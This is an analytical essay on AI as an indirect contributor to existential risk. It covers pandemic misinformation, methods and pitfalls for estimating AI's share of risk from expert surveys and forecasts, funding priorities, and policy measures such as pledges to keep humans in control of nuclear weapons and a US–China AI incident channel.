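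Widespread reliance on the same AI model could do harm even if nobody tried to manipulate the public. A newspaper, a court and a ministry are supposed to check one another. If all three rely on the same model, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement will no longer be good evidence that they are right. The false citations in the South African government's document came to light because journalists did not trust it and checked the sources themselves.

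### What the pandemic showed

Covid is the best available test of whether worse information makes a large danger harder to handle. CSER argues that false claims about cures, masks and the origin of the virus reduced trust in health authorities and slowed the public response. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen share this worry and point out that quarantines, masks and vaccination campaigns all depend on public cooperation. Both accounts are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how many infections or deaths misinformation caused.

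In a simple model of an epidemic, even a modest loss of cooperation can turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one. Suppose each infected person would infect four others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine prevents 90% of infections. If 90% of people accept the vaccine, 81% of the population is protected, so each infected person infects an average of 0.76 others and the outbreak shrinks. If only 75% accept it, the average rises to 1.3 and the outbreak grows.

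In this example, an increase in refusals from 10% to 25% is enough to make the outbreak grow. With a more contagious disease, in which each person would infect eight others, the outbreak would grow even if 90% accepted the vaccine. This illustrates Seger's argument that societies may need more epistemic security as they face new threats, because a level of cooperation that stopped one disease might not stop the next. But misinformation isn't always decisive. If only half the population would have accepted the vaccine anyway, a few more refusals would cause extra illness, but the outbreak would have grown without them.

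Covid provides little evidence about chatbots because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, well after the first vaccination campaigns. The AI that affected the early response was mostly the software that chose what people saw on social media. In the next pandemic, people will be able to ask a chatbot about every rumour they hear. That could help if the answers are accurate, as the experiments on recent assassinations suggest, but it could also spread errors quickly if the models rely on poor sources. In Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026), Sam Stockwell, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, warns that Britain is not equipped for AI threats during a crisis, but says that the same technology can strengthen democratic resilience.

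The pandemic also showed that a society can do some things well while its members disagree. Scientists developed effective vaccines in less than a year even though the public disagreed about where the virus came from. Some officials wrongly advised the public against masks early in the pandemic, and more trust in authorities would not have corrected that advice. People are safest if their trust in a source depends on how reliable it is, and AI could make reliability easier or harder to judge.

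Covid killed millions of people but never came close to destroying humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that could do so would have to be much deadlier, and it might affect behaviour differently. People who saw many of their neighbours dying would probably need less persuasion to stay at home. But the staff of power stations and food warehouses would have to keep working to keep everyone else alive, and they might refuse if they did not believe official assurances about protective equipment. Misinformation could therefore matter less among most of the public and more among this small group of workers.

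Damage to public knowledge might do more harm before an outbreak, if it left legislators too divided to fund disease surveillance or require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. But few voters follow such policies closely, so the policies' success may depend more on the competence of officials and the influence of lobbyists than on what the public believes.

Suppose a fifth of the 3.3% risk Ord attributes to engineered pandemics depends on how well governments and the public prepare and respond, and AI increases that part by a tenth. The total risk would rise by about 0.07 percentage points. If AI improved public knowledge and reduced that part by a tenth, the total would fall by the same amount. Persuasion experiments cannot show which is more likely, because they measure changes in opinion rather than how well a society copes with an emergency.

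Damage to institutions may matter more through its effect on the risk of AI takeover, because Ord considers that risk about three times as large. Preventing a takeover might depend more on whether a few government agencies still employ people who can tell when a company's safety evidence is wrong than on what most voters believe.

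## Whether AI's contribution can be estimated

The figure of 0.07 percentage points for AI's effect on pandemics shows how the calculation works, but its inputs are invented. A real estimate of AI's contribution to existential risk needs credible inputs. Researchers have begun to collect them, mostly by asking experts and experienced forecasters, but nobody has yet measured exactly the quantities in Ord's formula.

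### A chain of two guesses

Anyone estimating AI's contribution has to specify which two worlds they are comparing, what period the estimate covers, and whether it includes only permanent losses or any disaster that kills many people.

Suppose AI raises the chance of a great-power war this century by five percentage points, and such a war raises existential risk by five points. AI then adds 5% of 5%, or 0.25 percentage points, to existential risk through war. If each input could be anywhere from one to ten points, the result could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 point. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, 0.1 points, is ten times the lowest result and a tenth of the highest. A third input with the same tenfold uncertainty would make the highest result a thousand times the lowest.

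It is also unclear which number in such a range to report. If each input is equally likely to be one point or ten, there are four equally likely answers: 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Their average is about 0.3, although three of the four are 0.1 or less. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" for this reason when people multiply probabilities that are each uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should care about the average, because the highest of the four answers accounts for more than 80% of the expected risk.

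The inputs may not be independent either. AI that made war much more likely might also make it much more destructive. If the inputs were always both low or both high, the average would rise from 0.3 points to about 0.5.

The simple chain also omits wars that would have happened anyway but that AI makes more dangerous. A fuller version is

AI's contribution through war = p₁d₁ − p₀d₀

Here p is the chance of war, d is the existential risk that a war adds, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the worlds with and without the use of AI in question. If AI raises the chance of war from 20% to 25% and a war adds five percentage points of risk in both worlds, AI's contribution is still a quarter of a percentage point. If AI also raises that added risk from five points to six, its contribution doubles to half a point.

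### Why contributions do not add up

Suppose a catastrophe has a 6% probability and can happen only if a great-power war breaks out and the institutions that might contain the damage fail. Preventing the war would remove all six percentage points of risk, and so would keeping the institutions working. War and failed institutions therefore contribute six points each, which adds up to 12, twice the actual risk.

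Both figures are correct because each describes the effect of one change with everything else held fixed. A government that could prevent the war would be right to count all six points as the benefit, but repairing institutions would then no longer reduce this particular risk. Smaller improvements also overlap. If the two conditions are independent, halving the chance of war removes three points, and then halving the chance of institutional failure removes only another one and a half.

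Contributions can also add up to less than the total risk. If war and failed institutions were both certain to occur, and either alone would be enough to cause the catastrophe, preventing only one would not reduce the risk. Each would therefore have a contribution of zero, even though preventing both would remove the entire risk.

Ord's measure therefore works for judging a single intervention, or for choosing between two when only one is possible. It can't be used to add up the contributions of AI, war and weak institutions, or to give each a share of the total risk. Splitting the six points evenly between war and weak institutions wouldn't show what preventing war or repairing institutions would achieve.

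AI makes this harder because it can affect several conditions at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes AI as changing the speed and scale of existing risks and how they interact. Suppose the 6% is the risk without AI, and AI doubles both the chance of war and the chance that institutions fail. The risk rises to 24%, an increase of 18 points. A researcher who studied only AI's effect on war would find an increase of 6 points, as would one who studied only its effect on institutions. Adding their results would give 12 points, a third less than the full increase.

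Forecasts of nuclear risk show how this works in practice. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Nearly all of them then judged six policies for reducing the risk, separately and together.

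| | Sum of the six separate reductions | Reduction if each policy cut whatever risk remained | Forecast for all six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 94% | 65% | 50% |
| Median superforecaster | 43% | 36% | 42% |

The experts evidently thought that the policies' effects would partly overlap. The superforecasters' answers almost add up, so the amount of overlap is also a matter of judgement. Medians need not add up in any case, because the person with the middle answer on one policy may not have the middle answer on another.

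### Uncertainty about the sign

An estimate has to allow for the chance that AI reduces a danger. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI makes great-power war five percentage points more likely and a 40% chance that it makes war five points less likely. On average, AI raises the chance of war by one point. If war adds five points of existential risk, AI's expected contribution is 0.05 points, a fifth of what it would be if AI were certain to make war five points more likely. The true effect would still be 0.25 points in one direction or the other, so finding out which could be valuable.

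Williams and colleagues found this kind of disagreement about several events. The median participant thought that easier detection of missile submarines, one of the main ways AI might weaken deterrence, would not change the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Many others expected a change but disagreed about its direction. About half the experts and 60% of the superforecasters thought an accidental nuclear explosion would make a catastrophe more likely, while roughly 15% of participants thought it would make one less likely, in some cases because it might frighten governments into reducing the danger.

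A median estimate of zero can mean that most people expect no effect or that they expect large effects in opposite directions. Governments can safely ignore AI's effect if it is small, but their decisions matter a great deal if it is large and its direction depends on how countries use AI.

### What surveys have found

The best-known attempt to divide AI's existential risk between scenarios is a survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020. Seventy-five replied. The summary, published in 2021, reports how likely they considered each of five scenarios, assuming that AI had led to an existential catastrophe. One was a war between humans that AI had made worse and that would not have ended in catastrophe without AI. Another was deliberate misuse, and the other three involved AI systems that pursued the wrong goals.

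The median probability for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, while "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. Respondents disagreed widely despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes results missing from the survey's public summary, puts the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. If war accounted for about a tenth of that, AI would contribute roughly one percentage point of existential risk through war. But individual estimates of the total ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so a tenth could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 percentage points. Respondents in government or policy were slightly more worried about war and misuse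 than those in technology, which suggests that respondents' answers partly reflected what they spent their time thinking about.

Respondents to the survey had to divide 100% between scenarios, though Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios might overlap. For example, a war might lead developers to neglect safety and so cause an AI takeover. The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe also covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it.

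A newer survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covers more of the conditions that make other dangers worse. It used the Delphi method, in which 272 experts gave estimates, saw how the rest of the group answered and could then revise their own. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years. They considered competitive dynamics, centralisation of power and false information among the most severe.

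The 18 risks are not independent, since competition could cause a catastrophe by encouraging the development of dangerous weapons, which is another risk on the list. If they were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance that one or more of them led to a catastrophe within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set the threshold for a catastrophe far below an existential one. An outcome could qualify by killing more than a million people or causing more than $100 billion in losses.

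The Delphi study compares two worlds, one that continues as now and one with practical measures to reduce the risks. With those measures, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe falls from 18 to 5. Competitive dynamics and false information drop below the threshold, but centralisation of power does not.

### Forecasts that depend on AI

Another way to isolate AI's effect is to ask forecasters how likely a disaster is under different assumptions about AI. Williams and colleagues came close to doing this for nuclear war by asking about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would agree on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and stop using high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. Nobody whose answer the researchers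 analysed thought it would increase the risk.

The median reduction was 0.5 percentage points among experts and 0.04 among superforecasters. Estimating existential risk from these figures requires guessing what fraction of such catastrophes would be permanent.

| | If 1 in 50 nuclear catastrophes is existential | If 1 in 5 is existential |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |
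| Median superforecaster | 0.0008 points | 0.008 points |

Even one in fifty may be too high, because a war could kill 10 million people without threatening civilization elsewhere. The figures also cover only part of AI's effect on nuclear risk. The policy would not reassure a government that feared a rival's next breakthrough, and it would not bind India, Pakistan or North Korea. Participants answered in the summer of 2024, before developers released the models that militaries can use now.

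Those answers are still unusually useful because Williams and colleagues told participants to consider only what the policy would cause. An ordinary conditional forecast also reflects whatever else the condition suggests about the world. For example, the median expert's forecast of nuclear catastrophe roughly tripled on the assumption that fighting between Russia and the United States kills at least 500 people. Williams and colleagues warn against treating such changes as causal effects. Such fighting would also be evidence that relations between the two countries had become very bad, which is dangerous in itself.

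An invented example shows how misleading this could be for AI. Suppose the world is equally likely to become tense or calm, and the chance of nuclear war is 8% if it is tense and 2% if it is calm. AI has no effect on either figure, but governments put AI into their nuclear command systems in 80% of tense worlds and only 20% of calm ones. An accurate forecaster would give a 6.8% chance of war if governments adopt AI and 3.2% if they do not. The 3.6-point difference would come entirely from the tension.

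Estimates of the risk from AI depend on how quickly AI is assumed to progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate rises to 10%.

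In September, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts by four leading AI models on similar questions in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The table shows both sets of forecasts for 2100.

| | AI-related catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, with no assumption about AI progress | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Experts, if AI progresses rapidly | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
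| AI models, with no assumption about AI progress | 12.3% | 19% | 6.7 points |

Estimates of AI's contribution depend on how forecasters classify a war that AI has made more likely. Some argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same future and still disagree about whether a war counts as AI-related. This makes the overall result hard to interpret. Experts seem to expect rapid AI progress to add five percentage points to the risk of AI-related catastrophe and leave every other risk unchanged, which would be evidence against treating AI as an important risk factor if forecasters classified such wars the same way.

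The median expert attributed 67% of catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Those shares combine the risk of AI takeover with at least some of AI's indirect effects, in unknown proportions.

The AI models answered a narrower question, about catastrophes in which AI is the "proximate", or immediate, cause. That probably excludes many of the wars and pandemics that AI merely makes more likely. The remaining 6.7 points would then include both AI's indirect contribution and dangers unrelated to AI. Forecasters could separate the two by estimating the chance of a catastrophe without AI as its immediate cause, first assuming slow AI progress and then rapid progress. The difference would be an estimate of AI's indirect effect, as long as they counted only the effects of the faster progress.

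Another problem is that only one of the assumed futures will happen. If progress is rapid, people can eventually check the forecasts that assumed rapid progress, but not the ones that assumed slow progress. Estimating AI's contribution depends on the difference between the two, which can never be checked directly.

Forecasts about the early steps in a chain of events are easier to check. Experts in the same survey expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $70 billion if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. If progress is rapid, they also see about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. If the forecasts for the scenario that occurs are badly wrong, we will have less reason to trust the same people about longer chains that start with cyberattacks or failing democracies.

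### Causal models and base rates

A causal model breaks the path to a disaster into steps and gives each step a number. Engineers have long assessed nuclear power stations this way. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues apply the approach to AI because they think current assessments often rely on selective testing, leave assumptions undocumented and rarely seriously try to cover indirect dangers. Chin has drawn step-by-step paths for six kinds of AI catastrophe, including geopolitical ones, which show where someone might intervene.

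*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to estimate the numbers in a risk model. Researchers link each step in the model to a measure of what a language model can do. Experts then estimate each step's value at several levels of ability, giving a best guess and a range, and discuss the question as a group. For example, if ten groups a year attempted an attack and a better language model raised each group's chance of success from 2% to 3%, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 a year.

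Capability tests are fairly useful for estimating how much AI adds to the risk of misuse, because they can show whether a model helps someone write malicious code. They are much harder to apply to preventive war, because they can't measure how frightened a government will be of its rival's AI, and that fear may depend more on rumours than on what the AI can do. The same problem affects the escalation models of Kempkey and colleagues, who declined to put numbers on loss of control at all because they thought the result would be "false precision".

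The method also needs people who understand both AI and the danger in question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, reports that such experts are few and expensive to consult. Some participants wanted to test whether language models could stand in for them, while others worried that there was too little evidence that this works. By July 2026, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's main benchmark. That is encouraging for questions about the near future, but nobody can yet check AI or human forecasts of existential catastrophe against outcomes. The four models' own forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

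Base rates, which show how often something has happened before, depend less on opinion but still require choices. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four natural pandemics severe enough to matter for its question in the previous hundred years. That is a 4% chance per year, or a 33.5% chance of another within ten years if each year is independent. The 1918 influenza fell just outside the hundred-year window. Starting the count in 1918 would give five pandemics in 106 years and raise the ten-year chance to about 38%. The six forecasters who considered this evidence gave estimates from 10% to 30%, all lower than the simple base rate implied.

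There is no base rate for existential catastrophes, and powerful AI hasn't existed long enough to show whether it has made wars or pandemics more common. Historical records can suggest how often great powers would fight without advanced AI, but not how much AI changes that frequency. Researchers could combine the methods by taking the starting risk from history, the steps from a causal model, and AI's effect on each step from experts. But the result would be no more reliable than its weakest estimate, which would usually be the estimate of AI's effect.

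### Whether rough numbers help

People have good reasons to distrust such estimates. A figure such as 0.25 points looks like a measurement, and readers may forget the hundredfold range around it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence for skilled forecasting concerns events one to six months away, and that earlier forecasts of catastrophes have differed by factors of a hundred or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* leaves open whether accurate and inaccurate forecasters of events five to eight years ahead have different views about existential risk.

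Estimates can also be reported as measuring something they don't. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an early report on its expert panel. The report had presented answers as plain probabilities, although respondents were partly predicting other people's judgements. If a specialist organisation can make this mistake with its own survey, a politician quoting AI's "share" of catastrophic risk could easily make a worse one.

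Avoiding numbers also has drawbacks. In 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean success was likely. In a 2018 survey, people's interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%. Williams and colleagues also cite research in which replacing exact percentages with broader categories made political forecasts less accurate.

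Someone who writes that AI "significantly" increases existential risk by making war more likely is therefore still estimating how much AI raises the chance of war and how much war raises existential risk. "Significantly" could mean 0.01 percentage points or a whole point, and readers can't tell which. Kempkey and colleagues judge only the direction of each effect, which is more honest, but they could be right about the direction even if the effect is too small to matter.

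The stronger case is for using rough numbers to compare assumptions, but not publishing a single figure for AI's total contribution. In the example of AI in nuclear command, experts expected the policy to remove about 12 times as much risk as superforecasters did. The size of that disagreement would be hard to see without the numbers, and finding out why the two groups disagreed could narrow the estimate considerably.

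## Whether the framing helps to set priorities

A charity or government deciding whether to work on a risk factor needs to know how much existential risk the next million dollars or the next ten researchers would remove. Ord's measure instead gives the risk that would disappear if the factor were removed completely. Real budgets achieve much less than that, so even an exact figure for the factor's contribution would not be enough to make the decision.

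### Large factors and good targets

Effective altruists usually divide this question into three. Importance is the size of the problem, which for a risk factor is its contribution to total risk. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort currently goes into it. Multiplying the three gives the value of an extra dollar:

risk removed per extra dollar = (risk removed per 1% of the factor removed) × (percentage of the factor removed per 1% increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending per extra dollar)

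The table applies this to a large factor and a small one. The 1.7-point figure is Ord's estimate for great-power war, and the other inputs are invented.

| | Great-power war | AI errors in nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to existential risk | 1.7 points | 0.02 points |
| Current yearly spending on prevention | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Share of the factor that an extra $10 million would remove | 0.001% | 10% |
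| Existential risk removed | 0.000017 points | 0.002 points |

War is 85 times as large a factor, but the extra $10 million removes nearly 120 times as much risk when spent on warning systems as when spent on preventing war. This is partly because it doubles spending on warning systems but raises spending on preventing war by only a thousandth. Each 1% increase in spending also removes ten times as large a share of the targeted risk when it goes to warning systems.

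The advantage would shrink as money came in. Better warning systems can remove at most 0.02 points, and the second $10 million would probably achieve less than the first, so a funder with billions to spend would soon have to fund other work. Neglect can also be a bad sign, since everyone who looked into the field may have found nothing useful to do.

### Is everything a risk factor?

Almost any social problem has some connection to humanity's survival, so calling a problem an existential risk factor isn't enough to rank it above another. Bad school lunches, for example, would count as an existential risk factor because better lunches help children learn, educated adults may elect better governments, and better governments may stop pandemics.

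The risk-factor framing lets people justify what they already wanted to do. Someone who has campaigned against inequality for 20 years can now describe inequality as an existential risk factor, and may be right. But because they chose the cause for other reasons, working on it is very unlikely to be one of the best ways to prevent extinction.

People who worry mainly about AI takeover also complain that the label draws effort away from alignment. In the example above, $10 million for alignment research would do more good than $10 million for warning systems if it removed over 0.02% of the ten percentage points of risk that Ord attributes to misaligned AI. That threshold will seem low to people who think alignment research is making progress and high to those who doubt that the field can use more money well. Alignment loses only the people and money that would otherwise have gone to it, and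 a historian of arms control, for example, would probably not have become a machine-learning researcher.

Justin, a contributor to the EA Forum, argues for moving effort the other way, toward structural risks. Justin says these have long received less attention than misuse and misalignment, and that people can reduce them only by acting well in advance. Justin compares today's worries to those of the economist William Stanley Jevons, who feared in the nineteenth century that Britain would run out of coal. Britain kept burning fossil fuels, and the worse problems were ones Jevons had not considered, such as climate change. Similarly, there might be worse dangers from AI than takeover, which is only the most obvious one.

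The comparison with Jevons is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to fund. Justin concedes that Jevons could hardly have foreseen the scale of what was coming, so a Victorian philanthropist who accepted the argument would not have known what to fund instead. A coal shortage would also have left people alive and free to deal with later problems, which an AI takeover might not. Justin's proposal for research is more useful. Researchers would track a few AI capabilities that are both valuable and disruptive, project their effects, and look for weak points, much as climate researchers do.

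### Telling useful claims from empty ones

A claim that something is a risk factor becomes useful when it specifies a chain of causes, an alternative world for comparison, and an action that somebody could take. For example, a chatbot's error might enter an intelligence report and lead a president to misjudge a rival in a crisis. The alternative is a world where the same agencies require analysts to check every AI-generated claim against its source, a rule that a defence secretary could issue. There are many possible chains for AI-driven polarisation, but the claim lacks such an action until someone proposes a specific change, such as a different recommendation algorithm, and shows that it works. An advocate could still invent a chain, but other people could check each step.

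Funders could also prefer variables that lie on several paths, as Kempkey and colleagues recommend for conflict. Giving leaders more time to decide, for instance, might help in a nuclear crisis, a cyberattack and an AI accident. But broad variables are often hard to change. Nobody knows how to raise trust between governments by a given amount, for example, even though it affects almost every danger.

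Another precaution is to choose measures that would be worth having even if their connection to existential risk turned out to be weak. Backup systems that keep a hospital running during a cyberattack save lives whether or not such attacks could help bring down a civilization. But the more ordinary benefits a measure has, the more likely someone else is to pay for it. A funder concerned only with existential risk should therefore look for measures that hospitals and governments would not take on their own.

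### Pledges to keep humans in control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon*. The pledge concerns the order to launch, the last step before a nuclear war. It is not a treaty and has no inspections or penalties. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not yet formally committed to renouncing them.

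There is little sign that the pledge changed anyone's plans. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control to AI, The Edge Singapore reports. A month earlier, the United States had already ruled out using AI to get around its launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The main change was that China, which had reportedly resisted talks on nuclear arms for months, made such a declaration in public for the first time. That was a diplomatic achievement and may make later agreements easier, but it is weak evidence that war became less likely.

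Donald Trump and Xi reportedly went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC afterwards that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That wording covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. But "involved" could describe an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it, and "major" leaves out the small clashes that can start a crisis. Neither government has explained how the arrangement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

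Even a detailed pledge about launch decisions would leave much of the danger unaddressed, because a president could keep complete control of the launch order and still base it on a faulty AI assessment. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data. Under the stronger policy that Williams, Karger and colleagues asked experts about, governments would agree on a way to assess AI in nuclear command. Neither the 2024 pledge nor Bessent's account of the 2026 understanding includes such a method.

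Pledges require very little, so even a small chance of preventing a war could justify them. But they would do harm if leaders concluded that the problem was solved.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review addresses faults earlier in the chain that could lead a person to give a mistaken order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check on whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The organisation wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out such reviews with AI in mind. Reviewers could check, for instance, how a warning program behaves on data unlike its training data, or whether officers have enough time to question its results.

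A government can order a review of its own systems without trusting a rival, which makes reviews more tractable than most arms control. Formal arms control is in poor condition. Perry World House notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. However, a review does not oblige a government to fix the problems reviewers find, and outsiders may never see the results.

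AI also undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems work largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, or that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Few people are qualified to conduct better reviews, because developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

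Perry World House is more optimistic that rules can keep up with the technology. Military organisations adopt new tools slowly, so rules that governments agree on now could stay relevant for years. Companies have also published some of their standards and testing practices for AI, which are easier to cite in an agreement than those of a secret weapons programme.

Nuclear accidents are too rare to show directly whether reviews of command systems work. If the chance of an accidental launch were one in a thousand each year and reviews halved it, a country would have a 98% chance of going 20 years without an accidental launch if it did no reviews, and a 99% chance if it did them. A government could learn more by planting known faults in a copy of a command system and counting how many the reviewers found.

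### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

An AI agent that a Chinese company is testing might accidentally break into an American power company, and the American government might mistake this for an attack. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting such incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese government uses "AI". The channel is meant to reduce misunderstanding and give leaders more time to respond.

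The announcements so far commit the two countries to little more than talking. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, which incidents qualify, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release as part of the dialogue, but *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

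An alert would also have to be believable. A government that had ordered an attack would have reason to call it an accident, so an alert might reassure nobody if it were the first one ever sent and came during a crisis. It would be more credible if both sides had been reporting minor incidents for years, with enough technical evidence for the other to check. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want the two governments to talk regularly before they need to.

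Cooperation between the United States and China on AI risks depends on having the right people. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a May 2024 meeting in Geneva as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they learn.

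The arrangement is too new to see its effects. The two governments planned another exchange for November but had not announced a separate date by the 17th. They could test the channel before an emergency by sending unannounced practice alerts and timing how long someone with authority takes to reply. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed, separately, in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which may matter as much if ships or aircraft collide.

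None of this removes the fear of falling behind, which could cause a preventive war even if each side understood the other perfectly. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent described America's technological lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Tools that improve public reasoning

Correcting a rumour about a vaccine with a chatbot is only indirectly connected to preventing an existential catastrophe. The chatbot has to change people's minds, the change has to affect whether they get vaccinated, and enough people have to get vaccinated to slow an epidemic. But the evidence that a chatbot can change minds is better than the evidence for any part of the diplomatic measures, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand could test their chatbot in a randomised experiment, and researchers can't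 do the same with pledges in nuclear crises.

These tools create no binding commitments, since a company can alter or withdraw its chatbot. They have obvious everyday benefits, so health agencies and technology companies have their own reasons to pay for them. A funder concerned with existential risk might do more by supporting experiments that measure vaccinations rather than opinions, or by preparing tools for the first days of an outbreak.

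Funders will often face this choice between measures that act close to a catastrophe, whose effects are almost impossible to measure, and measures that act far from one, whose immediate effects are easy to measure. Funding only what is measurable would neglect the risks in nuclear command, while always favouring the measures closest to a catastrophe would mean paying for many meetings without evidence that they work.

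### How funders and researchers divide their effort

Longtermists devote most of their effort on AI to the direct risk. MacAskill estimates that they spend ten to a hundred times as much money and labour on AI safety as on the concentration of power. This is one person's judgement about one community, and it leaves out work on war and public knowledge. Google DeepMind acknowledges structural risks but excludes them from its technical safety plan.

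A lopsided division can be justified. If each doubling of effort solves the same share of a problem, money is best divided in proportion to importance multiplied by tractability. On Ord's figures, and assuming equal tractability, work on misaligned AI would then get about 100 times as much money as work on nuclear war, but only about six times as much as work on great-power war. The ratios differ because the figure for great-power war covers more than nuclear weapons.

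Counting only AI safety organisations would also miss many of the people who work on indirect risks. Perry World House is starting a project on AI and nuclear risk, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Arms Control Association work on it too, but a funder would probably list all three under nuclear policy. Ord reported in 2024 that funding for arms control had collapsed. Some work reduces both direct and indirect risks. Better security at AI companies, for example, makes it harder for terrorists to steal a dangerous model and easier for a developer to slow down without fearing that a rival will steal its work.

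Governments have far more money than any charity. Kimball says the nine nuclear-armed states are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to maintain and upgrade their arsenals. A thousandth of $100 billion would pay for the imaginary $10 million warning project ten times over, so a charity might achieve more by persuading one defence ministry to fund such work than by funding it directly.

What a person should work on depends heavily on what they already know. A machine-learning researcher who takes Ord's estimates seriously has good reason to work on alignment. An expert on the Chinese military would use little of their knowledge in alignment work, and could probably do more good by working out which incidents the new channel should cover.
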